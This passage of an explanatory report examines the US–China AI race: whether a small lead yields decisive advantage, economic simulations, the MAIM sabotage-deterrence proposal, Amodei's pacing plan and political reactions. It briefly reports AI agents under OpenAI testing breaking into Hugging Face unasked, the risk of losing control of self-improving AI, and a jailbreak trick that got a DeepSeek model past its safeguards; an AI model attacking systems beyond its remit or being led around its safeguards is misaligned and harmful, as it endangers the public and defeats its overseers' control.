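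Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be likely even when it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right that nobody can rule out an unknown weapon, but that possibility is not evidence that the leader could build one within months. A government also can't plan an attack around a weapon it only hopes its AI will invent.

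### How large the lead would have to be

Even if AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a country that is only slightly ahead might not gain one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country with level 30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, no single step is decisive, and the leader has to get far ahead to dominate.

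They doubt that anyone could get that far, because of diminishing returns, imitation and theft. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined major state. Reaching the higher levels would take much longer than a few months. As a last resort, a follower can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

People who expect very fast progress reply that AI could turn a short lead into a large one by speeding up its own development in an "intelligence explosion", and that better methods may avoid the diminishing returns. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research institute Forethought, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if countries don't agree to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.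 Progress would have to be 60 times as fast as normal for the same lead to be worth the 30 years in Kokotajlo's comparison with 1910. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) focuses on cases of rapid progress and lists unchallengeable dominance by one superpower as a possible result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a country that had lost control would not dominate anyone. This is a strong argument against trying to start one, but it offers the rival much less comfort. If the leader had an even chance of keeping control, the rival would still face an even chance of domination, as well as the danger from an AI that nobody controlled.

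They summarize their case with a game like the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing is worth 1 because of its risks, and holding back alone is worth 0. Racing alone starts at 4, but their doubts about dominance reduce it to 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these numbers, though, a state does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so even a slight chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice.

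Their argument therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation they discuss later, such as joint work on safety. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

### Winning through wealth

A leader might also use AI to become so rich that its rival could no longer compete. This would require data centres, power stations and chip factories, and businesses would have to learn to use the AI. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In one, the follower copies and invests until the leader's early gains fade. In the other, the leader's gains lead to further gains, making it increasingly hard for the follower to catch up.

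The report author's own summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes three ways a gap can make itself wider. AI may speed up AI research. Widespread use of AI may produce data that improve it and so lead to wider use. A country may also spend its income from AI on more chips and data centres, which earn it more income. This last process can work even if the rival's models are equally good.

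The study ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions and counted an advantage as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the simulations produced a decisive advantage, depending on how long the first advantage lasted and how easily investment could adjust. These percentages depend on the chosen assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. AI that speeds up AI research played a part in 96 per cent of the decisive cases. Only 82 simulations produced a decisive advantage without it, nearly all through investment in chips and data centres.

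Even in these simulations, dominance took years. When AI sped up its own development, the median time was about ten years and the fastest cases took about three. Without that speedup, the median was about 14.5 years. If two countries start with equal incomes and, after ten years of steady growth, the leader's income is 100 times its rival's, it is only about 1.6 times its rival's after the first year.

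The follower would have time to respond, but delay would make its response less likely to work. In the model, a follower can try to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of chips and other hardware. When the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, these measures still prevented dominance in over 90 per cent of the cases where it would have come from investment alone, but in only 12 per cent of those where AI was speeding up its own development. A weak early response worked better than a strong late one. But a follower that responded early would have to act while the gap was small, when it is hardest to tell whether the gap will last.

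The model measures income and leaves out military power and allies. In Fearon's example, the United States is vastly richer than North Korea, but its wealth has not allowed it to invade or control that small nuclear state. A dominant economy could cut a rival off from trade and win over the rival's allies, which would seriously hurt the rival but would not leave it defenseless against the leader.

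In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines how AGI might add to or reduce American and Chinese power. He argues that having AGI would not automatically make either country dominant.

Kahl doubts that either the United States or China will lead in everything. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he forecast an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies had the best models and controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 10 per cent for Chinese companies. But he thought China might lead in spreading cheaper AI around the world and in building it into factories, vehicles and robots. He thought an American decision in December 2025 to sell China some advanced chips made this outcome more likely.

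If Kahl is right, a lead in AI models might not turn into a lead in weapons, since the other country would be better at manufacturing weapons. His forecast is least likely to hold if AI becomes able to run factories and design robots by itself, because the country with the best models might then catch up in manufacturing.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A country that is behind could act before the leader is able to dominate it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now head of AI at Meta) proposed a kind of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If any country tried to build superintelligence and dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert sabotage, moving to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bombing the data centres as a last resort.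 This threat is meant to deter every country from making the attempt.

For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project in time and stop it. Each government must also believe that the others would act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this last condition is demanding, because a leader who has never heard of MAIM, or doesn't take it seriously, won't be deterred.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect MAIM to eventually stop working. Better methods and chips will let a developer build the same AI with less equipment, spread over many sites, so attacking a few large data centres will no longer stop it. A defender of MAIM can answer that a delay of several years is still worthwhile, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the time could be useful for safety work.

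Escalation is a more serious problem. A project that uses thousands of AIs to repair its own software may become very hard to hack. Even in wars between countries with strong hackers, few cyberattacks have done severe damage. If sabotage stops working, the only threat left is a missile strike on a nuclear power. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is hiding a project there.

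Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can limit these dangers. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to each other's actions, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also argue that threatening sabotage is cheaper than trying to win a race and less likely to fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing could lead to nuclear war too, and can't say whether racing or threatening sabotage is more dangerous.

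MAIM is especially awkward when the lead is small. Suppose A is six months ahead and an attack by B sets A back eight months. B is then two months ahead, and A has the same reason to attack B. Sabotage that B intended as self-defence would look to A like an attempt to win. Third parties might attack too. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it has no other way to compete in AI.

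### Would the trailing side attack?

All-out war between nuclear powers would destroy too much to be worth fighting over a shift in power, but a limited attack seems less destructive. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if Chinese planners thought the United States was about to build superintelligence, they would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. It suggests they might choose cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories.

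Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would go to war over AI now, because most leaders would regard superintelligence as science fiction. Either country also seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also lead to war more easily if each side thought the chips would decide the AI race.

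Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same Perry World House volume as Fearon, notes that China might not want to attack even if it expected to come second, because it could let the Americans do the expensive research, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. An attack would interrupt the research China hoped to copy. Copying is more attractive when the gap is a few months than when it is several years.

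Another contributor, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is more worried because AI could change the balance within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers had years to work out how to live with nuclear weapons. A government that thought its rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. It could make this mistake even if Fearon were right and its forces were safe.

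In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame much of the danger on the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose discouraging attacks on the American AI industry by making it better able to survive them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint and reassurance, over threats of preventive war.

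Protecting AI projects from attack undermines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on the projects being easy to disable. A rival that expects to catch up in a few months has little reason to attack a well-protected project and little chance of succeeding. But if the rival expects the leader to disarm it, good protection leaves it with only violent ways to stop the project. The leader would therefore need to protect its laboratories and also show that it was not preparing to attack its rival's nuclear forces.

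The rival's precautions could be dangerous too. It might keep more missiles ready to fire at short notice, or program them to need no further orders after launch. It might also let machines decide when to launch, which Rendall and colleagues think would appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, known as "dead hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Such measures would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but would also give people less time to discover that an alarm was false.

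## How have beliefs about winning shaped decisions on AI?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and President Donald Trump dismissed the idea the next day. Both men thought a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the United States could risk giving up some of its own lead to work on safety.

### What Anthropic wants from a lead

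In a May 2026 policy paper called *2028*, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and it wanted to extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. China would then not match a model released in America in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic argued that the delay would give democracies time to set rules for AI, secure their software against Chinese hackers and bargain with Beijing from a stronger position.

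It also wanted to avoid a close race for the sake of safety. If Chinese laboratories were level or just behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might be afraid to regulate them.

Anthropic does not expect a decisive strategic advantage. It rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster. But it thinks a short lead can matter in war, because a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Chinese government hackers could have used it to attack American power or water systems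 before anyone had repaired the flaws. A lead of months could therefore have caused serious harm, though far less than conquest.

The paper is less convincing on how to get a lead of one or two years. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimated that with tighter export controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic does not work out how many months' lead this would give, and so far Chinese developers have stayed close with far fewer chips.

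Anthropic has acted on these beliefs at some cost to itself. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on its behalf. But the export controls it wants would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei still thought a slowdown was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

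In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had begun helping to build its successors, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Second, in July a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

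His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, which would require an exemption from antitrust law. Third, democracies would seek agreements with China and other autocracies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these could start with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and later include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

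Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable results. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets outsiders watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down. In Amodei's plan, any real slowdown depends on other companies or governments.

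Amodei's main condition for pacing was that China must not overtake the United States. He hoped that pacing would give safety researchers an extra year or two. If American companies took an extra year while Chinese developers kept their speed, the Americans would go from leading by roughly three to eight months to trailing by four to nine. The deficit would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei therefore wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect American models from theft and stop Chinese companies from training on those models' answers. He thought a wider lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later.

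The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticizes him for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if export controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States, but they could still make an agreement harder to reach. Models of pacing differ on whether a wider lead helps.

Amodei compared his speed limit to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether it is training a new AI or answering questions about recipes. In 1952, American government advisers considered a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which would have been easier to check from a distance than Amodei's speed limit.

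The heads of rival companies welcomed the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path but that details remained to be worked out. None of them promised to slow down by a particular amount. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman and Musk supported the general idea without endorsing the whole plan.

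### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 13 September, Trump answered questions about the essay at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He conceded that the government could add "guardrails" but said "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as NPR reported in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

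Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken a similar view on 8 September, four days before the essay. He said that "nothing else would matter" if China were to "pull away" in AI, and that America's large defence budget would not protect it. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report, suggests that he was answering Americans who objected to data centres near their homes. He also said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. When a lawmaker remarked at a House hearing a week later that it didn't matter who developed superintelligence first, Bessent replied that it made a big difference whether good or bad people controlled it (etnet's *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026)).

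Neither man said how large a lead would have to be or what the winner could do with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were just as vague in 1949, when they called a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb intolerable. Bessent described a rival that is pulling away, which is much worse than a rival a few months ahead and within reach. By his standard, a short American slowdown would be dangerous only if it let China get too far ahead for the United States to catch up.

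Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country needed some safety measures but would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to pass rules in an emergency session. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He said they didn't need anyone's permission, and he suspected that they also feared lawsuits over cyberattacks. Any company can slow down by itself, as Sacks said, but Amodei's second step is meant for companies that would slow down only if their competitors did, and those companies can't easily agree to do that without the government's help.

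### What Beijing says

Chinese state media thought the essay was about holding China back. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial reported by The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial mainly objected that Amodei wanted to choke off China's development first, widen the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown (ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026)). The summary is hostile, but he did propose widening the lead before seeking the more ambitious limits.

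NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial as arguing that shutting China out would worsen the danger of losing control of AI. Amodei's essay had said that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. China's Foreign Ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

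Some people in China fear American dominance. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China was so determined to lead in AI because it would never let any country dominate the technology. He was not speaking for the government, but his reasoning is the same as Bessent's with the countries reversed. If both governments think this way, each will take the other's effort to stay ahead as proof that it has to hurry.

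The US and Chinese governments still agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which they set up around the time of President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in late September. The hotline could help them avoid a misunderstanding, but it doesn't require either side to give up any of its lead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, sixteen days after Trump's remarks in Ireland, his administration and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for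 the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone can develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei noted that the accord backed measures similar to his embedded evaluators. The White House had therefore accepted something close to his first step, which reduces the United States' lead little or not at all, but not the limits on speed in his second.

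Amodei now wanted Congress to go further and require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the United States is far enough ahead that fear of China is not a strong objection. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

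### Who gains from talk of a race?

Companies have a financial interest in how the government sees the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that the industry has used fear of China to win contracts and avoid regulation. The article draws on research by its author and three others, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three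 times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022.

Companies have used the same fear to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic argues that the United States will win by keeping chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells them, argues that the United States wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company favors the policy that would help its own business, which is a good reason to examine their arguments closely, but either could still be right.

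Transformer also disputes that China is racing to AGI. The Chinese government's main AI plan, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about using AI across the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 only promises to explore ways of developing general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for one large project. Some Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

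The United States and China are still rivals in AI. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and its best models are now only months behind. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces are already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China have legitimate concerns. It makes the stronger claim that the two countries are not racing for a decisive strategic advantage, and Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of such a race a "dangerous fiction". China's published plans support this claim, but they are weak evidence of what China would do if it came to believe superintelligence was close.

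The American government's language may push China towards a race. At the start of an AI plan released in the summer of 2025, the White House declared a race for "global dominance". A participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

Critics suspect the same kind of self-interest behind the calls to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new safety rules would burden small companies most and protect Anthropic from competition. It adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which could make it harder for Accenture to criticize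 Anthropic.

### Has rivalry changed safety decisions?

Two developers have changed their written safety policies with competitors in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, and the overall risk could not rise meaningfully. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

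These are documented effects of rivalry on policy, but they don't show that either company released a particular model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have used. A profile of Amodei reposted on Readwise describes Anthropic racing to keep up with competitors in the days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while also raising billions of dollars. The company was clearly under pressure, but the profile doesn't show that it cut a test short or weakened a safeguard.

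Anthropic's claim that a close race with China would make developers careless is also plausible, but its evidence doesn't link carelessness to a narrow lead. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but the top American laboratories were even closer to each other in the race, and their models refused malicious requests much more often.

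Beliefs about winning have influenced some government decisions on AI more clearly than others. Transformer traces the American chip controls of October 2022 partly to the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Sacks later said that DeepSeek's R1 model had proved Trump right, because the order held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the model can't have been the reason for his decision.

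Beliefs about winning had a less certain effect on California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The warning about China may have helped turn opinion against the bill without causing the veto.

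Developers don't always put speed first. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen the safeguards. Altman also said he would put off taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

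Competition may also be weakening the new evaluations. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. With fuller access, those evaluators could check whether a company shortens its tests when a rival catches up.
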